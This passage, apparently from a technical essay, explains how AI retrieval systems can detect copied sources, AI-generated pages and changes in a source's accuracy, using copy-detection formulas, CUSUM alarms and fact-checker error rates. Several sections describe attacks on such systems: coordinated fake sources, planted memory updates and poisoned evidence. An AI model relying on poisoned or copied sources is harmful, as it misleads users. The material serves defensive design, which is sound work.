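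Language models often treat such copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets. With one report, the small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reports under different outlets' names, it accepted 90%. The even smaller Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%, but accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried the same outlet's name. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims with one report.

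A note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one story made little difference to the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, accepted none of the claims once it had the note. So a capable model can allow for copying if told about it, but the system has to detect the copying first.

### Shared errors give copying away

Two accurate sources agree most of the time even if neither has heard of the other, because each question has only one right answer. It usually has many wrong answers, however, so two sources that make the same mistakes probably got them from the same place. Six years before the Google study in the previous section, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned this idea into a formula. In terms of odds, it is

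odds of copying = starting odds × T^(shared true values) × F^(shared false values) × D^(differing values)

where

T = 1 − c + c/(1 − e)

F = 1 − c + c × n/e

D = 1 − c

Here e is how often a source errs when it works independently, c is the share of its values that a copier copies, and n is the number of possible false values for each item. Dong and colleagues' usual settings were e = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100. With these, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each item on which the two sources differ divides them by 5.

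Suppose two sources both cover 12 items and agree on 10 of them, and the starting odds of copying are 1 to 4. The probability of copying is 6% if all 10 shared values are true, but above 99.9% if two of them are false.

The result depends heavily on n. For a yes/no claim there is only one wrong answer, and a shared error multiplies the odds by just 4.2. A verification agent that looks for copying should therefore compare names, dates and figures. Sources can also easily make some common mistakes independently, such as naming a chief executive who was replaced last month. Dong and colleagues extended the formula to give these mistakes less weight.

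To use the formula, the system needs to know which values are false, but working that out requires knowing who copied whom. Dong and colleagues solve this by alternating between the two questions, much like the truth discovery methods described earlier. In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. One site is right about all five researchers and another is right about three. The remaining three share a set of mostly wrong answers because two copied the third. A plain vote gets three researchers' employers wrong.

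On the first pass, the method puts the probability of copying at 87% for the two better sites, which agree on three researchers, and at 99% among the other three. After it discounts the likely copies and votes again, the two better sites turn out to share only true values, so their probability of copying falls to 18%. The other three also share false values, so their probabilities stay at 97% or more. The method now gets four of the five researchers right, and it gets the fifth once it also weights the sites by accuracy.

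Accuracy can also show who copied whom. If the values two sources share are about as accurate as one source's values overall, but much more or less accurate than the other's, the other source probably did the copying.

### Timing and common text

A record of when each source changed its entries adds more evidence of copying, but a source that always updates late may simply be slow. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009), a companion paper by the same three researchers, lists signs that distinguish a copier from a slow updater. Two sources are suspicious if each catches only some changes, but both catch the same ones at about the same time. A source is also suspicious if it adds a value after it has stopped being true. The researchers followed 12 restaurant guides to Manhattan for eight weeks and found that one, FoodBuzz, added restaurants that had already closed.

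Their model also allows a source to start or stop copying. At each date, it estimates whether two sources are independent, one is copying the other, or one is a copier that is not copying at that date. In simulations with 20 dates, it estimated when an independent source began to copy to within half a date on average, and when a copier stopped to within two dates. Measuring a source's accuracy may not reveal that it has begun to copy, since it might copy from a very good source.

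The gain on real data was small. The researchers telephoned 467 restaurants that at least one guide had dropped, and 280 had closed. When the system allowed for copying, 86% of the restaurants it labelled closed had actually closed, up from 83%, but it found 87% of the closed restaurants, down from 88%. Nobody knew which guides had really copied, so the test could not directly check how well the system detected copying.

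Comparing texts is simpler and needs no record of past claims. Metales and colleagues cut each article into overlapping sequences of five words and called two articles copies if they shared at least 60% of their combined sequences. This caught 92% of reprints that had lost their credit line, opening and last paragraphs, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

To detect rewrites, the researchers counted how many of the people, places and organisations in a report did not appear in an earlier, similar one. A lack of new names suggests copying, because an independent reporter usually finds somebody new to quote. The test ranked rewrites as more copy-like than independent reports 98% to 99% of the time, but it recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one. A rewriter can also weaken the test by inventing a few names.

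Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that a system can't, in general, tell from the text of reports how many separate origins they have, since two honest observers may write the same sentence and one observer's account may reach the system in ten different wordings. In Bara's experiments, rewording the reports strongly affected how many groups a text-matching method found, while a fourfold change in the number of real origins hardly affected that count. A system that sends out its own agents has an advantage because it can record which document each agent read and pass this record along with the agent's summary.

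### Discounting a copy

Ignoring every suspected copier would waste evidence, because a copier may check some values or add its own. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava count the sources one at a time and give each one the weight

weight = product of (1 − c × P(copying)) over the sources already counted

where P(copying) is the probability of copying between the new source and each earlier one. If it is 99% for every pair among the five pages and c is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.208, 0.043, 0.009 and 0.002. The five pages together count as 1.26 sources, and the claim's probability is 4^1.26 to 1, or 85%. This is slightly more than the 80% for pure copies because the method assumes that a copier finds a fifth of its values independently.

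Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They compared the results with the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Weights for accuracy only | 79% |
| Discount for copying only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, plus credit for similar names | 89% |

Being widely copied did not mean a bookshop was accurate. A plain vote among the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most got only 58% of the author lists right. In simulations with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without allowing for copying did worse than a plain vote. RA-RAG's weighted voting has the same weakness.

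A careful attacker can still get a false value accepted. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 fake sources that copied everything from one another did not change a single value. But four fake sources were enough if they all gave the same false value, copied only 80% of their values and were otherwise accurate. The same kind of attacker needed more than 700 sources to get five false values accepted. The method therefore protects a source's record as a whole much better than it protects any one claim.

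A designer using a language model can skip the arithmetic and show the model only one report from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real news articles with inserted claims, using both the five-word test and the test for new names. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9% when the lies spread by copying, to 14% when an AI had reworded them, and to 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

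Telling the model to count each source once is easier still, but it can backfire. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and calculated the correct probability for every case. When reports from the same source erred independently, all six were worth counting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction in all 744 of these cases, which took their answers from almost exactly right to wrong by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error). The instruction did help the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were pure copies. The instruction makes sense only after the system has established that the reports are copies.

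### When the common origin is AI text

AI makes it easy to produce pages that say the same thing in different words. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. They studied 5.1 million pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The estimated share was 12% on the best-connected websites and 27% on the least connected.

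Other figures differ because they count different things. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles in summer 2025, while Graphite, a marketing firm, found that AI now writes about as many new online articles as people do. For a system that retrieves pages, the most relevant figure is the AI-written share of the pages it uses. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) of Graphite ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their test questions. It classified 39% as partly or wholly AI-written in January 2026 and 43% in June. They didn't correct for detector errors, and most of the questions asked for the best product, place or person, topics that attract a lot of marketing.

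Twenty AI summaries of the same ten articles add little evidence to those articles, even if the summaries are accurate, and a search engine may still rank them first. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using 1,000 search questions with known answers. For each question, they collected ten pages through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, then wrote 20 more, each combining a random selection of the originals in the style of pages written to rank high in search. They added one AI page per question in each of 20 rounds, which raised the AI share of the pool from zero to 67%.

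They ranked the pages with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and separately with a language model. The table gives the BM25 results first, then the language model results.

| AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 68% / 70% |

By the last round, AI pages also made up 87% and 82% of the citations. Anyone tracking only the share of correct answers would have missed this change. The correct answer appeared in 67% of the AI pages, compared with 52% of the original Google pages. Each AI page had already merged several originals, which may be why ten of them together did no better than ten ordinary pages.

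In a second condition, the AI pages were meant to mislead. The model wrote an eye-catching page without seeing the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. With keyword ranking, these pages filled 24% of the top ten when they made up half the pool, and 19% at the end. With language-model ranking, they filled 0.1% or less. Even with keyword ranking, the model that wrote the answers rarely cited them (0.5% of citations at most), and the share of correct answers fell only from 68% to 66%. These crude falsehoods were therefore easier to keep out than competent summaries.

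The experiment's design has some limits. People published no new pages while the AI pages accumulated, and models from one family did all the writing, ranking, answering and judging. Every AI page in the main condition also drew on the original articles, whereas on the real web an AI may read pages that it or another AI wrote.

### When a model reads its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated this loop. They had a model answer a question ten times using pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited. They then had the model expand an answer into an online article, which they added to the references for the next round. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

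A question counted as collapsed when its ten answers had become essentially the same. For questions such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", every answer had to name the same restaurants. For advice questions, another model had to judge the answers to be paraphrases of each other. Collapse occurred in 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (80%). The three versions of the simulation differed in how they introduced the model's own articles, and the table shows the results for 101 restaurant-type questions with GPT-5.2 Chat.

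| Version | What happens in each round | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's articles replace every reference | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one reference | 3% | 88% |
| Search | One article joins the pool, and a search picks ten passages | 2% | 77% |

After one round of Replace One, when the model had written only one of its five to ten references, 23% of the questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when all the references were replaced. In a control run without any of the model's own articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

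Chance partly determined which answer won. When Druck and Smith ran the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" nine times from the same starting pages, a different set of names survived each time. One name that had appeared in half of the first answers was in all of the final answers in one run, while another that had appeared often vanished. A reader who saw only the final answers would have mistaken them for a firm consensus.

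In the round after the first article appeared, the model cited 39% of its own articles, 9% of the other AI-written pages and 7% of the human-written ones. Some of this gap could reflect quality, because the model's articles answered the question more directly. To control for this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate all the references and kept only those with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The model still cited 38% of its own articles in this group and 13% of the others. In a regression with eight quality scores, a page was 26 percentage points more likely to be cited if the model had written it, while AI authorship in general did not raise the chance.

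This is good evidence that quality is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show what else contributes. The model may favour text in its own style, or it may favour any page that agrees with the answer it was going to give. In the second case, an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer could have the same effect, and no AI detector would flag it.

Graphite has a commercial interest in these results. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that the company advises businesses on how to become more visible in AI search. A finding that one page can change an AI's answers makes such advice look valuable. Some features of the simulations also favour collapse. Two of the versions guarantee that the model sees its own articles, and in all three nobody else publishes anything. The simulations show that the loop can happen with current retrieval methods, but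 not how far it has gone on the real web. Most of the questions were also matters of opinion, where variety is useful, whereas answers to a factual question, such as when a shop closes, should be the same.

### Why accuracy can't show the loss, and what can

Suppose an assistant takes a majority vote among five independent pages, each right 80% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time. Another assistant reads five copies of one page that is right 94% of the time. The two assistants are equally accurate, so a test of accuracy won't show that the second lacks independent sources until something goes wrong. Then one source goes bad, and its accuracy falls to 20%. If it is one of the five independent pages, the first assistant's accuracy drops to 85%. If it is the page that the others copied, the second assistant's accuracy drops to 20%, and its five pages still agree.

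Adding agents doesn't restore independence if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that shared a news feed. More than half still accepted a rumour after a majority vote, and also after review by a judge with access to the original material.

A system can start measuring the independence of its sources by estimating how many separate origins are behind an answer. It groups the pages it used by origin, squares each group's share of the pages, and divides 1 by the sum of the squares to get the effective number of origins. For example, if six of ten pages trace back to one article, two to another, and one each to two more, the effective number of origins is 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 2.4. The estimate depends on correct grouping, and it will be too high if the system counts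 reworded copies as separate origins.

The verification agent's records can be used to check for copying without comparing wording. If two sources each get 95% of the same 200 claims right and err independently, they should share about 0.5 errors on average (200 × 0.05 × 0.05). Eight shared errors would be a clear sign of a common origin, even though both sources are 95% accurate.

An operator can watch for AI text by tracking its share of the pool, the top results and the citations, as Yu, Kim and Kim did. If the share grows from one stage to the next, as it did from 67% to 81% to 87% with keyword ranking, the system favours AI pages. The operator can also ask a fixed set of open questions ten times each month and compare the answers, as Druck and Smith did. In one of their larger experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. Such a rise is a reason to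 check the sources, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because people may have settled the question in the meantime.

It also helps to remove one origin, with all its copies, and answer the question again to see how much of the answer depended on that group. Removing a single page changes little when four copies remain. None of these measures can show whether the common origin is right. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when AI agents all see a problem through the same representation, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the group, which a verification agent can't supply if it searches the same pages as the assistant it checks.

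## Detecting that a source has changed

When the source in the running example drops from 95% to 80% accuracy, a trust score with a forgetting factor slowly follows it down. A few chance errors can lower the same score, so a falling score doesn't tell the system whether anything has changed. For that it needs an alarm, which is a rule for deciding when the recent errors are too many to put down to bad luck. A verification agent collects the evidence by repeating six steps:

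1. Pick some of the claims that the assistant took from the source.
2. Restate each claim as a question with a definite answer.
3. Look for the answer in evidence that the source did not supply.
4. Log the result with its date and subject.
5. Update a running statistic for the source.
6. Raise an alarm if the statistic crosses a threshold, and otherwise carry on.

The software should run this loop whether or not the assistant asks for it. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a pilot with 31 maths problems in which tools returned wrong results. Agents that had to reconsider every result recovered each time, while those that could choose whether to check did less well, apparently because they seldom checked. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, so the perfect recovery rate may not carry over to harder work.

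### Which claims to check

The simplest approach is to check a random sample of claims. Schlichtkrull suggests that agents instead copy human fact-checkers, who spend their limited time on the claims that could do the most harm. This protects the agent's answers better, but it distorts the statistic. If even a good source is wrong about 15% of its most surprising claims, an agent that checks only those and compares the result with the source's usual 5% error rate will wrongly conclude that the source has gone bad. The agent can avoid this by using a random sample for the statistic and checking risky claims separately.

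Small language models are also poor at choosing which statements to check. On one test set in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026), Gemma 3 4B found 90% of the statements worth checking, but it did so by marking 66% of all statements, when only 27% were worth checking.

The sample should cover each subject separately. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that sell access to the same openly available AI models. One company's copy of Llama 3.3 solved 56% of a set of maths problems, while the best copy solved 96%. On general knowledge the same company scored 78%, within 6 points of the best. An agent that tested it only on general knowledge would have missed the fault.

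### Asking the question

A sentence such as "the new fee starts next month" is hard to check on its own. The agent has to turn it into a question that specifies the place and date, such as "What did the city charge for parking on July 1, 2026?" It should also split up any claim that contains several facts.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give some evidence for splitting claims into parts. Their checker, which their company sells, does this and sends each part to models from different providers. Among 558 claims about news articles, mostly summaries of several sentences, 57 had no support in the article. GauntletScore caught 33 of these, while one of its models reading each summary as a whole caught 21. GauntletScore got 15 claims right that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

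The question should leave out the source's name and record. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 800 fact-checked claims, with invented profiles of the people posting them. Every model doubted a claim more if the poster had two earlier posts rated false. In the six models that gave ratings from 0 to 100, doubt rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The added doubt may be sensible when a model answers a user, but in a log it counts the source's past twice, because a poor record leads the checker to reject more claims and those rejections make the record worse.

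*RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite images, instead shows its verifier each tool's past performance, so that the verifier is stricter with tools that have done badly. This is reasonable for deciding whether to use a result, but the tool's record needs a separate verdict from a checker that hasn't seen the record.

When the source is a tool or another AI agent, the verification agent can skip the search and ask questions whose answers it already knows. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, recommends such tests before an agent delegates real work, but warns that good tests take a lot of effort to design and don't show how the source will behave later.

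### Claims that nobody can check

The log should include a third outcome, "unverifiable", besides true and false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by a language model. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the audit could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, but the share it found false stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable. An agent that logged every unconfirmed claim as an error would conclude that accuracy had fallen sharply.

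*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) handles such cases simply, by leaving the running statistic unchanged whenever an observation is invalid. A source could then escape notice by moving to claims that nobody can check, so the agent should also track the share of the source's claims that are unverifiable.

### A running score for the alarm

The standard statistic is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It compares two explanations for the results, in this case that the source is still right 95% of the time or that it is now right only 80% of the time. An error is 0.20/0.05 = 4 times as likely under the second explanation. A correct claim is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios together would measure the evidence for a change, and taking logarithms turns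 the multiplication into addition:

after an error: score ← score + ln(0.20/0.05) = score + 1.39

after a correct claim: score ← score + ln(0.80/0.95) = score − 0.17, but never below 0

The agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, say 5. Four errors are enough if no more than three correct claims come between them.

The floor at zero keeps a long good record from delaying detection of a change. Without it, the 200 old claims would have left the score at 10 × 1.39 − 190 × 0.17, or about −19. The agent would need about 134 extra checks after the change to bring the score back to zero.

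While the source is good, the score moves by 0.05 × 1.39 − 0.95 × 0.17 = −0.09 per check on average, so it stays near the floor. After the change it moves by

0.20 × 1.39 − 0.80 × 0.17 = +0.14

and it needs about 5/0.14 = 36 checks to reach the threshold. The 0.14 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two explanations apart. As Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the delay is roughly the threshold divided by this number.

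The estimate ignores two details. The last error usually carries the score past the threshold, which makes the true delay longer, and the floor cancels some downward steps, which makes it shorter. A calculation over every possible score gives an average of 33 checks from a score of zero, so the estimate is slightly too high here.

The number of days this takes depends on how many claims the agent checks each day. If the assistant takes ten claims a day from the source and the agent checks them all, 36 checks take less than four days, and the assistant takes in about seven false claims. At one check a day, they take more than a month, and the assistant takes in about 72 false claims. When the alarm sounds, the system can use the last time the score was zero as an estimate of when the source changed, and recheck the claims it has stored since then.

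### False alarms

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but also causes more false alarms. For a threshold b, the average number of checks between false alarms is at least e^b.

| Threshold | Approximate delay | Checks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | at least 20 |
| 5 | 36 | at least 148 |
| 7 | 50 | at least 1,097 |

The guarantee is very cautious. For a threshold of 5 in the running example, the full calculation gives about one false alarm per 2,600 checks. An agent that checks one claim a day from each of 1,000 good sources would still raise a false alarm every two or three days.

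According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the mathematician Gary Lorden was the first to state the trade-off as a problem with a definite answer, in 1971. He fixed the average time between false alarms, looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay, and found that CUSUM comes close to it. The result assumes that the accuracy before and after the change is known and that errors occur independently. Real errors often come in clusters, such as six in one bad article, and simulation on real data can then give a more realistic threshold. The developers of the earth observation monitor ran 2,000 simulations on clean images and chose a threshold that only 5% of the runs reached.

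### Small and gradual declines

CUSUM is much better at detecting the change it was designed for than a smaller one. If the source in the example falls to 90% accuracy instead of 80%, the score changes by an average of 0.10 × 1.39 − 0.90 × 0.17 = −0.02 per check, so it keeps returning to the floor and triggers an alarm only by chance. The score tends to climb only if accuracy falls below about 89%. A second score designed for a drop to 90% would add 0.69 for an error and subtract 0.05 for a correct claim, but it would need about 240 checks to detect that drop. Running both scores side by side covers both cases but produces more false alarms.

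He and colleagues saw the same weakness in simulations built from recorded answers. When an AI provider's quality dropped suddenly, their detector sent 1.3% of queries to a provider below the required standard, about the same as the best rival method (1.4%). When quality declined gradually, their detector sent 5.3% of queries to such a provider, compared with 1.3% for the best rival method.

A baseline that keeps updating makes this worse. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a CUSUM that kept updating its estimate of the normal level after a change, so the estimate drifted towards the new level and the score stopped rising. The agent should therefore freeze the 95% baseline when it starts monitoring and revise it only after a deliberate review.

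### Windows and Bayesian methods

A fixed window is easier to explain to whoever has to act on the alarm. Suppose the agent checks claims in batches of 40 and raises an alarm if a batch has six or more errors. A source that is right 95% of the time triggers the alarm in 1.4% of batches, or once per 2,900 checks, about as often as CUSUM with a threshold of 5. One that is right 80% of the time triggers it in 84% of batches. If the change comes at the start of a batch, the agent needs 48 checks on average to notice, compared with 33 for CUSUM, because the error count restarts with each batch and the evidence from the previous one is lost.

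Bayesian changepoint detection keeps a probability for every possible date of the change. It can report, for example, a 70% chance that the source has changed, most likely in the second week of March. The designer has to estimate how often sources change. *Lightweight Change Detection* compared it with CUSUM for groups of agents estimating a shared quantity. The Bayesian method reset itself by mistake more often, and its estimates were up to four times less precise when all the agents could communicate. Its computation grew with the square of the length of the history, while CUSUM needed 40 bytes of memory. CUSUM is a sensible default for an agent watching thousands of sources.

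Any of these is likely to work better than an occasional full review. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, a system that retested every provider after each 400 queries sent 17.3% of its queries to substandard providers, but only 0.45% when the researchers added continuous monitoring based on CUSUM. Monitoring needs a steady supply of results. In another simulation, the share of substandard answers rose from 0.28% with feedback on every query to 4.57% with feedback on one in 20. The researchers also ran their system live for 36 hours, but no provider collapsed in that time, so the evidence on detection comes from the simulations.

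### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the agent has judged every claim correctly. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims. While the source is good, the share of claims it flags is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

and after the change it is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20%

A flag now adds ln(0.20/0.0875) = 0.83 to the score, and an unflagged claim subtracts 0.13. Once the source has changed, the score rises by an average of 0.06 per check instead of 0.14, so the delay grows to 83 checks.

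If a designer ignores the checker's mistakes and keeps the original steps of 1.39 and 0.17, false flags keep pushing the score up, causing a false alarm about every 270 checks instead of every 2,600.

A person could recheck only the flagged claims, which are about nine in every 100 while the source is good. If the person removes all the false flags, the delay drops from 83 checks to 46. Whether that is worth the person's time depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

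### How accurate automated fact-checkers are

The rates of 80% and 5% are realistic for some kinds of claim and too optimistic for others. The table shows the delays that error rates from two 2026 studies would give in the running example, assuming the designer knows the rates.

| Checker and test | Errors caught | True claims flagged | Delay in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 36 |
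| Claude Opus 4.6, easy citation errors | 97% | 5% | 63 |
| Checker assumed above | 80% | 5% | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard citation errors | 83% | 12% | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, hard citation errors | 54% | 5% | 169 |
| Single model, claims against documents | 67% | 11% | 195 |
| GauntletScore, claims against documents | 77% | 18% | 231 |

The citation figures come from *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tested 14 model configurations. None matched the assumed checker on hard errors. The configurations that caught more than 80% of hard errors also flagged at least 12% of good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one that flagged as few as 5% of good citations, and it missed nearly half the hard errors.

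The last two rows come from Hobbs and Hinson's test of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that might or might not support it. GauntletScore did better than the single model on the usual measure, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of true claims accepted. But it would take longer to detect that a source has changed, because the real errors are hard to see among its false flags. Of 100 claims from a source that is right 95% of the time, it would flag about 17 true claims and 4 false ones. A designer choosing a checker for this job should prioritize a low rate of false flags over a high catch rate.

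These tests supplied the evidence, which makes the task easier. The best result of this kind is in *SciTrue* (2026), where a group of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 reached 96.2% on scientific claims. But the claims came in pairs, and the system used the pairing as a clue, which an agent checking single claims couldn't do.

AI agents are less accurate at checking claims when they can't access the evidence. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), most agents detected over 80% of invented court cases, but none could reliably spot a wrong page number, because many cases' page numbers appear only in paid databases. An agent would therefore benefit from recording which kinds of claim it can check and keeping a separate error rate for each kind.

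Political claims are harder still. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-step scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Working from memory, standard models had F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3, and web search helped only moderately. The best model reached 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mostly had to find the right article and copy its rating. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and choosing among six labels is much harder than separating true from false. According to Schlichtkrull, the best systems in 2024 judged 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly.

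The assumed rates are achievable for dates, prices and official figures with a public record. For contested claims on the open web, a designer should plan for a detection delay of 150 to 250 checks, or have people do some of the checking.

The checker's error rates can change too. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy depends on how much material is in the prompt and where the relevant evidence appears. Changing the checker's prompt or model can therefore make many unrelated sources appear to change on the same day. When that happens, the operator should examine the checker before the sources.

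### Signals that need no fact-checking

An agent can notice some changes before it checks any new claims. For example, a domain's registration may show a new owner, the regular writers' names may disappear, or a tool may report a new version number. The agent can also count articles. If a site publishes ten a day on average and the number varies at random, 20 or more in a day should happen by chance less than once in nine months. Quality inspectors call this kind of test a Shewhart chart. It compares only the latest observation with a limit, so it catches large jumps quickly but misses small shifts.

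Mittal proposes a strict rule for AI agents that delegate work to one another. Each agent would publish its measured reliability, the test used to measure it, the software version and an expiry date, for example 30 days ahead. When the version changes, all earlier evidence would expire and the agent would have to pass its tests again. Mittal argues that evidence about the old version doesn't establish the new version's reliability. The proposal is supported by a simulation with invented parameters, and there are no measurements from a working network.

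In the running example, the rule would erase the source's record of 190 correct claims out of 200 as soon as the source changed its software. This seems right when a different model takes over behind a tool. It is harsh when a weekly update only fixes a spelling mistake, and a tool with frequent releases would never build up a record. A milder rule keeps the old record, with its 95% accuracy, but counts it as only ten claims. After 40 new checks at 80% accuracy, the estimate would then be (9.5 + 32)/(10 + 40) = 83%, compared with 92.5% if the old record kept its full weight.

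The agent can also use an event to detect a change sooner. If it sets the CUSUM score to 2.5, halfway to the alarm threshold, when a site changes hands, the delay falls from 36 checks to about 18. This raises the risk of a false alarm for a while, which is reasonable just after a sale.

Many changes leave no such signal. He and colleagues found that AI providers with the same technical label could differ sharply in accuracy, and that price did not reliably indicate quality. Across three measurements of the market over 43 days, prices hardly changed, but one provider that had been the cheapest acceptable choice for a task fell below the required standard.

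Attackers can also learn what a system looks for. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, studied assistants that remember a user's preferences and must tell a real change of mind from a planted one. They considered rules that use only two clues, the channel a new statement came through and the time since something last confirmed the old belief. For any such rule,

share of planted changes accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

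where δ (delta) measures how different the two clues look for real and planted changes, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If an attacker can imitate real changes well enough to bring δ down to 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%. Their own system also uses the history of the belief. Planted statements succeeded against it 11.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a filter that looked only at where a statement came from. But when the attacker adapted to the system, the figure rose to 24.7%. For sources, this suggests using an event as a reason to check more claims, and leaving the verdict to the checks.

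### When the checker reads the same bad pages

The loop depends on its third step, finding evidence that did not come from the source. An agent that finds only copies of a false claim will log the claim as true.

Suppose this happens for half of the source's errors. The checker that caught 80% of errors now catches 40%. It flags 6.75% of claims while the source is good and 12% after the change. If the designer knows this and adjusts the steps, the delay is about 277 checks. If the designer still believes in the 80%, the steps stay at 0.83 and 0.13, and the score changes after the source goes bad by

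0.12 × 0.83 − 0.88 × 0.13 = −0.02

per check. It drifts back to zero, and the log shows a source that is doing well.

Using several models does not solve this if they all read the same evidence, as with the agents that shared a news feed. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two of its three models agree, but in the test all three read the same document. Models can also have the same gaps in knowledge as the source. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims are easy to catch because they break arithmetic or contradict a well-indexed fact, while others take as much expertise to detect as writing the correct answer would.

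A small independent audit helps more. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a judge accepted 70% of a failing provider's wrong answers as correct, and the system sent 7.4% of its queries to substandard providers. Testing providers on questions with known answers before admitting them did not help (the share was 9.2%), because the provider went bad after it was admitted. When the researchers also compared a random 5% of current answers with the truth, the share fell to 2.3%. With a judge that accepted 90% of the wrong answers, the audit reduced the share from 37% to 7%.

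The agent can audit a web source by checking records with a different origin, such as a company's official filing or a statistics office's own table, or by phoning the shop. It can also keep a few good references out of the assistant's search and use them only for checking. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of earlier fact-checks, because false claims often come back, but warns that attackers can plant material in whatever a checker relies on. The reserved references therefore need checking too. Mittal finds the same problem with the outside parties that certify AI agents, and avoids an endless chain of authorities by relying on results that the user can observe directly.

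## Telling deserved from undeserved loss of trust

A source can lose a system's trust without making an error. This happens when the system has no outside evidence about a claim and compares the claim with what it already believes. If the claim seems unlikely, the system trusts the source less, even if the claim is true. The alarms in the previous section can't catch this mistake because they treat every verdict in the log as correct.

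*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes two ways to learn how reliable a source is. Outcome-based updating compares past reports with what turned out to be true, as when a manufacturer judges a pregnancy test by which women later prove to be pregnant. Expectation-based updating compares each report with what the listener currently believes. The Beta score is outcome-based as long as the verification agent uses outside evidence. RA-RAG's voting is closer to expectation-based, since it scores each source against whichever answer is currently winning.

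### How a true claim can cost a source its trust

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model of expectation-based updating in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In it, a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss, and the listener doesn't know which. Each report changes the listener's view of both the claim and the source.

Suppose a system thinks a source is 80% likely to be perfectly reliable, and the source reports something that the system considers only 10% likely. There are two ways this report could have come about:

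the source is reliable and the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

the source is guessing and happened to say "true": 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

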